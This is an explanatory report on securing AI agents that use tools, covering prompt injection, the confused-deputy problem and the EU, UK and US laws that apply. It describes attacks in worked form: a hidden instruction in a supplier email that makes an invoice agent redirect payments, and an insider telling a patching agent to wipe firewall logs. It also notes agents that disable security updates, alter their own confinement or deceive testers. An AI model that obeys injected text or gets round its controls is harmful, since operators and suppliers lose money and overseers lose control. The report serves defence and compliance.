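# Security duties for AI agents with access to operational systems: prompt injection, tool misuse, and how the risks are assessed and reported

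## What an agent with tools is and how prompt injection works

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Until recently, most people used these models in chat windows, where a bad answer did harm only if somebody acted on it. Organisations now also build them into AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with few or no human approvals between steps. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or issuing a payment. Many tools give the agent access to operational systems, meaning the live systems an organisation's work depends on, as opposed to test copies.

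Tools turn an old weakness of language models into a serious security problem. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text so that the model treats it as an instruction its operator did not intend. If an agent reads email, anyone who can email it can try this. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies and researchers for their views on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's summary of the same filings, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), puts injection through outside content first in its list of threats and names several respondents who thought defences inside the model were insufficient.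 Two of them, CrowdStrike and Elastic, sell security software and have a commercial reason to think so. Perplexity, which sells AI products, took the same view.

### The parts of an agent and the loop that joins them

A model relies on ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness, to carry out actions such as opening a mailbox. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for example by calling a function the model has selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The list should also include the agent's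 instructions, which are the current task and the system prompt, a standing text in which the operator sets out the agent's job.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $a_t$ is the action it produces at step $t$, usually a tool call with its arguments filled in. To the right of the bar stands everything the model has to go on. The user's prompt is $p$. The trajectory $Tr_{t-1}$ is the list of all earlier actions, each paired with the "observation" that came back from it. Memory, $M_t$, holds the system prompt, preferences and summaries that persist from one task to the next. The software carries out the action, something changes in the outside world, an observation comes back, and the software adds the new pair to the trajectory and runs the model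 again. (The tilde means that the action is a random sample, so an agent that behaved well once may behave differently on an identical second run.)

An email the agent has read enters this formula as an observation. It appears to the right of the bar with the operator's instructions, and the model computes its next action from everything there at once.

### One supplier email, harmless and then hostile

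In a hypothetical example, the EU electricity-distribution subsidiary of a US company listed in New York runs an invoice agent. Each month the agent reads about 4,000 supplier emails and handles €6 million in payments. It can look up the records of 1,200 suppliers, edit their bank details and issue payments.

An email arrives from a firm that maintains transformers, with an invoice for €18,000. The agent calls its mailbox tool, which returns the text of the email as an observation. The model then outputs a call to look up the supplier. The bank account in the supplier's record matches the one on the invoice. The model next outputs a call to pay €18,000 to that account. The agent receives a confirmation and goes on to the next email.

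Suppose the same invented email also contains an instruction, hidden from anyone viewing the invoice, to replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. The mailbox tool returns both the visible and the hidden text. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, its next call edits the supplier's record and the one after that sends €18,000 to the attacker. The attacker needs no stolen password. The agent has permission to make every call, so the log shows a routine change of details followed by a routine payment. The false account also stays in the record, so the payment for next month's genuine invoice may go to the attacker too unless a check catches the mismatch.

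The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar scenario, in which an attacker gets into a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and from there changes contracts and approves payments. They too note that the actions run under a trusted identity and look legitimate in the logs, which delays detection.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and plain error

The attack on the invented invoice agent is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the agent and instead places text in content that the agent reads. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the system, as in one of the Australian centre's scenarios. An insider from outside the IT group asks an agent that installs software patches to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access across the file system, so it does both.

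NIST stresses that in indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. An organisation can vet its users and ban those who misbehave, but neither measure stops an attack by a stranger who sends an email.

Prompt injection is hard to define exactly because honest emails contain instructions too. Nearly every invoice asks for payment to a particular account by a particular date. Suppliers also change banks, and a truthful email announcing a new account could lead to the same tool call as the hostile one. Siu and colleagues criticise an earlier definition that counts any data containing a prompt as an injection, because it would also include legitimate requests. Under their definition, an indirect injection occurs only when the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give it and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.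 A direct injection occurs when input from an authorised user conflicts with the objective set by higher-ranking instructions, such as the system prompt.

Applying these definitions requires knowing which input caused which action, and where that input came from. Siu and colleagues assume idealised functions that supply this information, and acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist. The definitions are therefore more useful for judging a design or an incident than for building a filter.

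An agent can also do damage without an attacker. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists the behaviour of uncompromised models as a separate risk from hostile input and deliberately planted backdoors. The Australian centre gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they cause reboots. Similarly, the invented invoice agent might pay twice because a supplier sent a reminder. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has reported a real case of autonomous and deceptive behaviour "without specific prompting", during tests with some safeguards deliberately off.

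Tool misuse is harmful use of a tool that the agent is permitted to call, whether an attacker or the agent's own error causes it. The cause affects which remedies work. A filter for hostile text does not stop an agent from mistakenly paying twice, but a cap on payments limits the loss from either cause.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a website weakness that has been around for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database will run as a command, and may be able to read or alter everything in the database. Websites can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the query first and supplies the visitor's input afterwards,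 so the database can never interpret that input as an instruction.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. The article argues against the comparison but first acknowledges that the two attacks are similar. In the article's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The model then treats data as an instruction, much as a database does in SQL injection.

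Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in how the machine handles instructions and data. A database engine processes the two differently, so a fix can enforce a distinction that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that operation marks the operator's sentence as a command and the supplier's as data. The usual defences try to detect injected text, train the model to rank instructions above data, or highlight for the model which part is data. David C argues that all of them try to add a distinction that the technology itself does not contain. They can make a successful attack less likely, but they don't rule it out as a parameterised query does for SQL injection. David C considers it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

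Later work mostly strengthens the case. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference between SQL injection and prompt injection to grammar. SQL's formal grammar lets a parser tell code from data, but natural language has no equivalent, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering measures that do not create a hard security boundary.

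There is now a proof as well. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) establishes that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and outside content in the same way and lack an enforced separation between them. The proof has three parts:

- The model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from once all text has the same kind of internal representation.
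- Untrusted text enters the same computation that determines what the model does next.
- Finite training cannot guarantee the same response to every one of the endlessly many ways of wording an instruction.

The theorem's condition leaves open an architecture with separate channels for instructions and data, which the paper calls for. "Never" is therefore probably best read as "never in models built like today's". Such a change had not arrived in June 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, considers the problem still open at the level of architecture.

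Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do harm without containing any instruction, because it can end up in the arguments of a tool call. A forged invoice with the wrong account number and no hidden text would be enough to deceive the invented invoice agent, and might well deceive a human clerk too.

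### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted component that is misled into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep statistics on its own use. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information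 was lost.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The output routine was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the compiler gained its extra permission. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because other files were also sensitive and some requests to write in that directory could be legitimate. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them separate. He favoured using capabilities, which are objects that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not pass one for the billing file without having the right to write to it.

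In the invented example, the invoice agent plays the compiler's role, since it can edit bank records and the sender of the email cannot. The difference, according to David C, is that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, while a language model stays confusable whatever they do to it. But Hardy's fix changed what authority reached the compiler with each request, rather than relying on the compiler's judgement about file names, and that idea carries over to agents. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email would then be unable to change bank details.

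### What follows, and what does not

If no available defence removes prompt injection, some risk remains after every control is in place. Security practitioners call this residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If the system cannot tolerate the residual risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. NIST similarly advises designers to assume that injection is possible wherever a model receives untrusted input.

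Agents differ in how easy they are to attack and in how much damage an attack can do. Marking outside content as data makes injection harder, and NIST observes that testing before deployment can close off enough routes that an attack takes more effort or skill than many would-be attackers can manage. According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, an injection that may achieve little in a tightly confined agent with narrow permissions could leak data or alter systems in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

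Limits outside the model can still work, because the NCSC's argument concerns what happens inside it. A payment system that refuses transfers to any recently changed account will refuse them whatever text the model has read. But an outside limit can fail if it permits the harmful action or if the agent can alter it. Fogel, in Poireault's account, described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed, and others in which the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its confinement. According to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency's interim advice of August 2026 was that organisations should not rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. The agency also warned that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them.

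### Duties, guidance and standards; providers and deployers

A binding duty is a requirement that a regulator or court can enforce. Official guidance on agents is not binding, even when it sounds compulsory. NIST calls its taxonomy of attacks "voluntary guidelines", and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners "recommend" that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invented invoice agent, which pays out €6 million a month for an electricity distributor, is hard to reconcile with that advice, but ignoring the advice does not in itself break any law.

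A standard is a technical specification from a standards body. One example is ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI. David C aligns his recommendations with it. Standards are voluntary, even those with "requirements" in the title, unless a law or a contract gives them force. Under EU law, once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, those who follow it are presumed to meet the law it covers.

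An organisation's duties often depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. The invented subsidiary is a deployer. It is also the invoice agent's provider if its engineers built the agent around a bought-in model and the subsidiary put it into service under its own name.

The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to keep improving their models' resistance to prompt injection, and deployers to confine the agent, restrict its access and monitor what it does. The hypothetical subsidiary, for example, cannot retrain a model it has bought, but it can decide whether an agent that reads supplier email may also edit bank details.

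## Finding which European Union laws apply

The EU has no law specifically about AI agents. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), its general law on artificial intelligence, regulates "AI systems" and does not define the word "agent". In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify certain AI systems. An organisation therefore has to work out its duties from what its agent does.

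*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for finding which EU laws apply to an agent. It starts from the observation that most agents share one basic design, so the design reveals little about their legal obligations. An agent that summarises meeting notes and one that screens job applicants may run on the same software, but only the screening agent falls under the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, the strictest category short of an outright ban.

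### The inventory

The procedure begins with a list of everything the agent can do outside itself, all the data it can read or produce, every system it connects to, and every person whose rights it can affect. The organisation then puts four questions to each tool in turn:

- Does the tool process personal data? If so, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies.
- Does it interface with a connected product, such as a smart meter, or a related service? That points to the Data Act.
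- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform? That points to the Digital Services Act.
- Does it operate in a regulated sector? Then the sector's own law applies, for example NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in essential sectors.

Every law that turns up for any tool goes on the organisation's list.

The full compliance programme of Nannini and colleagues places the inventory well after the step that classifies the system under the AI Act. Smith's short summary of the same work, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, puts the inventory before classification. Smith's order is more practical, since nobody can classify an agent without knowing what it does.

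The four questions also miss the Cyber Resilience Act, which has a separate step in the programme, and the Product Liability Directive. Two more questions would fill the gap: does anyone outside the organisation receive software to install, and could a malfunction injure someone or damage their property?

The inventory for the invented invoice agent is short. Most of the emails it reads contain the names and contact details of suppliers' staff. The records it edits include bank accounts, which are personal data when the supplier is a sole trader. It makes payments through the company's bank. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the contents of every email also go there, a connection that is easy to overlook. The people affected are the suppliers' staff, the sole traders who might not get paid, and any employees named in the correspondence.

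The GDPR applies, and nothing on the list involves a connected product or a public platform. The answer to the sector question is yes, because NIS2 covers electricity distribution. NIS2 applies because of who runs the agent, whatever the agent's task. In Nannini and colleagues' table of common agent types, the entry for accounting agents describes almost exactly this work, including triggering the payment. But that entry mentions the GDPR, credit scoring and investment advice, and leaves out NIS2. A reader who relied only on that entry would miss one of the two main security laws that bind this operator.

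The main EU laws with a bearing on an agent's security are these:

| Law | Who it binds | Security it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that decide how and why to process personal data (controllers), and those that process it for them (processors) | Measures appropriate to the risk to individuals, with regular testing | 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 21 | "Essential" and "important" entities in listed sectors, including energy | Proportionate risk management, including access control, supply-chain security and vulnerability handling | 18 October 2024, through national laws, some of them late |
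| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial entities; their technology suppliers mostly through contracts | Technology risk management, resilience testing, control of supplier risk | 17 January 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Adversarial testing; adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | 2 August 2025 |
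| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software; importers and distributors have lesser duties | Secure design, no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and security support for normally at least five years | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for the rest |
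| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some others in the supply chain | No separate security duty, but strict liability for damage that a defective product causes | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Two dates in the April 2026 paper need correcting. It advised providers to treat August 2026 as the legal start of the high-risk duties, but the European Parliament and Council have since postponed them. Its tables also give October 2027 as the date the CRA applies in full. The correct date is 11 December 2027, which appears in the paper's own text and in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a note on the final guidance by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The error may come from the deadline for some of the technical standards supporting the CRA, which is the end of October 2027.

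### GDPR and NIS2: the duties that bind the operator now

Article 32 of the GDPR, which contains no rule about AI, requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm to individuals. The invented subsidiary is the controller of the personal data in its supplier emails. A vendor that runs the model on the subsidiary's behalf would normally be a processor and have its own duty under Article 32.

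On 18 February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on agents and the GDPR. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was the first EU data protection authority to focus its analysis mainly on the agent's architecture rather than just its outputs. The AEPD starts from the principle that the controller that deployed an agent and determined its purposes remains responsible for the processing, even if the agent chooses each operation itself. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a company running an agent for a client needs a documented legal analysis of whether it acts as controller, processor or joint controller.

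The guidance is most specific about memory, which the AEPD treats as a high-risk area. An organisation should keep an agent's memory separate between users and between processing activities, set strict retention periods, and be able to erase data from memory on request. These measures matter for security as well as privacy. If the invoice agent stores notes from one supplier's email and consults them while handling another's, the first supplier's data can leak into the agent's dealings with the second, and an instruction planted in the first email can stay in memory long after the agent has processed that email. The AEPD also adopts a "rule of two" about which powers an agent should not combine without human oversight. In the same month, the Dutch authority warned that an organisation deploying a highly autonomous agent with broad access remains fully accountable for it.

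Nannini and colleagues add the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. They think it applies whenever an agent reads an inbox. This is clearest when the agent has access to other people's private messages, and less obvious when a company's own software opens mail addressed to the company.

NIS2 covers more of the invoice agent's work than the GDPR does, because it isn't limited to personal data. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations in its listed sectors, and a distributor that pays suppliers €72 million a year is unlikely to be small. Nannini and colleagues illustrate NIS2 with an agent that monitors an energy utility's industrial control systems and repairs faults by itself. The invoice agent has no contact with such systems, but Article 21 covers the network and information systems an entity uses "for their operations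 or for the provision of their services", and accounts payable is part of operations. Altering a supplier's bank details damages the integrity of data in such a system, whether or not the supplier is a natural person.

Article 21 of NIS2 lists minimum measures, including risk analysis, access control, secure acquisition and development of systems, and procedures for judging whether the measures work. The list also includes security in relationships with direct suppliers, which would cover the model's vendor. The measures must be proportionate, so the subsidiary can reasonably spend less on securing the invoice agent than on securing grid control. The subsidiary's management body must approve the measures and oversee them. Since NIS2 is a directive, the enforceable text is the national law that implements it, and a company operating in several member states may have to read more than one such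 law.

A successful prompt injection does not in itself breach either law. A regulator would have to judge whether the measures the operator had in place before the attack were appropriate. The UK's cybersecurity agency has told organisations to plan for injection to succeed, so an operator whose only defence was a warning in the system prompt would probably struggle to show that its measures were appropriate.

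DORA applies to an electricity distributor's bank but not to the distributor itself. Within finance, it takes precedence over NIS2 on risk management and incident reporting. DORA will affect a company that sells an agent to banks mainly through its contracts with them, unless the European financial supervisors designate the company as a critical supplier, in which case they oversee it directly. The supervisors published their first list in November 2025.

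### Why the AI Act's high-risk rules probably do not apply

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III. Two of those uses are close to the invoice agent's work. One is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, which the agent doesn't do. The other is critical infrastructure, which deserves closer attention from an electricity distributor.

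The infrastructure entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in areas that include the supply of electricity. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council tightened the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies only if its provider intends it to avert or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to the safety of property, or if its failure endangers health and safety. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or efficiency do not qualify, and paying invoices appears to be such a use. The definition does mention property, so theft of money could arguably count as a danger, but the phrase concerns the safety of property, and the rule on dangerous failures leaves property out.

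This classification is still only probable, because the Commission's guidelines on classification were a draft when the amendment appeared, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports. The classification could also change with the agent's tools. If the subsidiary let the same agent schedule emergency repairs or switch equipment off, a failure might endanger people, and the agent would need to be classified again.

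If the agent were high-risk, Article 15 would bind its provider. The provider would be the subsidiary if it had built the agent itself, or the US parent if the parent had built it and supplied it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act applies to providers wherever they are established. A high-risk system already in service before the new duties start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Owners of agents often swap models and add tools, so whether the duties apply to an existing agent will often depend on which changes count as significant.

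Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. They must evaluate and adversarially test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it belongs in the category. The cybersecurity duty covers the model itself, for example against theft, and the testing duty is about large-scale harm, so neither entitles a deployer such as the invented subsidiary to a model that resists malicious instructions in an invoice.

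### Does Article 15 cover prompt injection?

Nannini and colleagues cite the cybersecurity rule as Article 15(4), as does Smith, but it is Article 15(5) in the adopted text, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces. Paragraph 4 deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as an invoice agent paying twice after a reminder, so anyone who copies that reference into a contract or an audit will point to the wrong duty. The split between the paragraphs roughly follows a distinction in machine-learning research, described in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), between output changes that an adversary causes and those that arise without one.

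Paragraph 5 begins with a general rule. High-risk systems must be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" exploit a system vulnerability to change how the systems are used, what they produce or how well they work. It then lists the attacks that technical solutions must address "where appropriate":

- manipulation of the training data ("data poisoning") or of pre-trained components ("model poisoning")
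- "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the text also calls "adversarial examples or model evasion"
- "confidentiality attacks or model flaws"

The list does not name prompt injection. The closest item is the one about inputs, and whether it fits depends on what counts as a mistake. The standard adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier misreads it. A model that obeys a hidden line in an invoice has read the line correctly and followed it as an instruction, as its developers trained it to do. From the operator's side, though, the model has clearly made a mistake, because it treated a stranger's text as an order. "Model flaws" might also cover prompt injection.

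This argument matters less than it seems because the supplier-email attack meets every part of the general rule. An unauthorised third party changes what the agent does by exploiting a weakness in the system. The word "include" before the list also shows that the list is not complete. The Act's recital on cyberattacks, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the threat broadly too, including attacks on the system's digital assets and on the infrastructure beneath it.

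Other cases fit less well. An employee who manipulates an agent he is authorised to use is not an unauthorised third party in any ordinary sense. A forged invoice with a false account number and no hidden instruction comes from an outsider, but it exploits a "system vulnerability" only if failing to check bank details counts as one.

### The critics and the reply

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They say its drafters could not have considered highly capable, autonomous agents, which came later. In their view, the attacks named in Article 15 are "discrete, familiar threats", unlike hidden instructions in content an agent comes across. They also object that only model providers must deal with misuse, while agent providers face only general cybersecurity requirements.

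Their criticism also covers the Act's treatment of accuracy and human oversight. The accuracy metric is based on outputs being either correct or incorrect, which suits a classifier better than an agent balancing several aims. The oversight rules depend on a person being able to press stop and leave the system in a safe state, which may not be possible if an agent has already sent money.

Smith argues that the Act deliberately leaves agents undefined because it regulates AI systems whatever their architecture, and an agent meets every element of the legal definition of an AI system. In Smith's view, autonomy and tool use increase certain risks, but the framework already addresses those risks in principle. Nannini and colleagues conclude from the Act's general wording that the software around the model must enforce limits on the agent's privileges, because a line in the prompt such as "do not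 delete files" is only a suggestion.

Both sides accept that the Act applies but disagree about whether its general terms tell a provider enough. The reply is right that the wording covers prompt injection, and a longer list of attacks would soon be out of date. The critics are right that the Act gives no measure for "resilient". Article 15 requires an agent to withstand injection but doesn't specify whether one success in a hundred attempts is acceptable. Enforcing limits outside the model is good engineering, but the requirement to do so is an interpretation of Article 15, not part of its text. Gardhouse and Oueslati want harmonised standards that deal with agents explicitly, and Nannini and colleagues concede that the current drafts cover agents only in part.

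After the postponement, the Act's requirements do not apply to any high-risk system before December 2027. The reply therefore went too far on one point, where Smith wrote that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot meet those requirements and that this was "the legal position now, not a future risk". The argument about drift itself may well hold.

### Online agents and the Cyber Resilience Act

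The CRA covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software with a data connection, together with any remote data processing they depend on. Whether an agent sold purely as an online service counts was uncertain until the Commission adopted its guidance on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the guidance, software counts only if the supplier provides it for users to operate on their side, usually by downloading or installing it. Software that runs remotely for users to access usually falls outside the CRA. A purely online agent therefore usually isn't covered, as Nannini and colleagues had tentatively concluded. The guidance isn't binding, and a court could take another view.

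Many agents, though, are only partly online. A vendor may also supply an email plug-in, a phone app or a connector that runs inside the customer's network. That component is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), and its presence can bring the online part under the Act too. Under the Commission's test, as set out in the guide at cyberresilienceact.eu, the processing must take place at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without that processing, and the manufacturer must have developed the software or be responsible for its development. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the example of a locally installed component that works only with the vendor's own servers, and notes that the CRA may cover both parts.

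If the plug-in's vendor sends text to a model that another company built and runs, the condition about who developed the software probably excludes the model from the vendor's product, even though the model makes all of the agent's decisions. The vendor's risk assessment would still have to address what the model might do.

If the invented subsidiary built the invoice agent for its own use, it has placed nothing on the market and is not a manufacturer under the CRA, although the AI Act would treat it as a provider. If it bought an installable agent, the CRA applies to the vendor, and an update could restart the vendor's obligations. Orrick notes that an update counts as a "substantial modification" if, for example, it significantly alters the product's cybersecurity risk. Giving an agent that only reads invoices the power to pay them would probably count.

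Falling under the CRA also has an advantage: a high-risk AI system that is a CRA product and meets the CRA's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This presumption of conformity comes from Article 12 of the CRA, and the European Parliament and Council have now copied it into Article 42(3) of the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues describe it as compliance with one law substituting for compliance with the other. According to the amendment's recital, however, the presumption holds only in so far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. A declaration based on encryption and password rules would do little to show resilience against prompt injection. The presumption does not cover accuracy or robustness, and the provider of a purely online agent cannot use it at all.

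### Known exploitable vulnerabilities

Annex I of the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires manufacturers to make products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is a known vulnerability that attackers can exploit, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it may never be fully mitigated. From December 2027, the rule taken literally would bar any product from the EU market if it lets a language model read outside text.

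There are good reasons not to read the requirement that way. It applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable", so it is part of a risk-based scheme. The CRA also defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operational conditions. The assessment therefore has to cover the whole product, including the limits around the model. If an attacker can make an email agent write a silly summary, but the agent has no tool for sending, deleting or paying, the model is open to injection but the product arguably has no exploitable vulnerability of any consequence. If the same model had a payment tool and no independent check, the product would have such a vulnerability.

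Orrick reports that, in its guidance, the Commission accepts that a manufacturer cannot eliminate risk entirely. But the manufacturer must measure the remaining risk against the legal requirements, not against its own risk tolerance or costs. If the available measures can't reduce the risk enough, it may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. In some cases, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also allows a manufacturer to argue that an essential requirement is incompatible with the nature of its product. The manufacturer would then have to document the constraint and compensate for it in other ways.

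A product open to prompt injection can probably comply if the manufacturer knows of no way for a successful injection to cause serious harm. A general weakness in language models should not by itself make a product non-compliant, but a working attack on that particular product could. If a researcher has shown the vendor an email that makes its agent change bank details, the product has a known exploitable vulnerability, and the vendor must close that route before selling it. No court has ruled on this question.

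### Liability after the damage is done

The revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability when a defective product causes harm, so an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. An agent sold purely online counts as a product under the Directive, which covers software however the supplier delivers it. A vendor outside the CRA can therefore still face claims. The Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which leaves fault-based claims to national law.

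The product-safety laws also matter in these cases. Nannini and colleagues describe a breach of the AI Act's essential requirements as strong evidence of a defect. The Directive goes a little further. The court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, and the manufacturer then has to rebut that presumption.

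Nannini and colleagues give the example of a financial agent that works from stale data and costs a client money, but the Directive covers a narrower range of losses than this suggests. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data, and excludes business property, business data and purely financial loss. If a hostile email made the invoice agent send €18,000 to a thief, neither the subsidiary nor the unpaid transformer firm could recover the money from the agent's vendor under this Directive. They would have to rely on their contracts or on national law.

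## Finding which duties apply in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general law on the security of AI agents, so organisations there have to find their duties in older rules on honest trading, accounting, personal data, finance, health records and essential services. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's guide to UK and EU rules, recommends starting by listing what the agent does to the outside world. Because most of the older rules predate agents, the next step is to check whether each one is worded broadly enough to cover software that acts on its own.

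Mishcon de Reya note that these duties mainly protect users and other outsiders, whereas corporate security teams are used to protecting their own organisation. In the invented example of the invoice agent, a thief who diverts €18,000 steals from the company, so a rule about customers' personal data may not apply.

### Promises, unfairness and accounting controls in the United States

The broadest US rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices across most of the economy, though not at banks. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, proposed a policy statement on AI in July 2026. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* reports that the proposed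 statement expressly says that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

Broken security promises easily meet that test. A vendor that advertises its agent as immune to prompt injection makes a claim most specialists would call false. A retailer that promises to restrict access to customer records but lets an email-reading agent search all of them has a similar problem, even if nobody attacks the agent.

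The FTC can treat a practice as unfair even if the company made no promise, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Customers can hardly avoid an injury from an agent they don't know exists. In 2025 the FTC settled a case against the web host GoDaddy that alleged both deception and unfairness. The company had allegedly advertised reasonable security while making mistakes that a careless owner of an agent could also make, such as failing to keep an inventory of its systems, log security events properly or separate its hosting service from less secure parts of its network.

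The FTC does not yet seem to have brought such a case over an agent. Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counts at least 13 actions since September 2024, all about marketing claims. The article appears to be machine-written, so the count is only a rough guide, but it fits other evidence of the Commission's priorities. The FTC's notice of the July proposal is about companies that distort their systems' output for undisclosed ideological ends, not about security. Holland & Knight (2026) link the agency's approach to the federal AI Action Plan's aim of limiting enforcement theories that may impede innovation, while keeping the power to police deception. For now, a company is probably at more risk from a false statement about its agent's security than from weak security alone.

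Section 5 protects consumers, so it would do little about the theft from the invented subsidiary. The Securities Exchange Act fits better because it requires companies listed in the US to keep internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. The duty extends to the subsidiaries they control, so the listed parent needs such controls over the invoice agent's payments.

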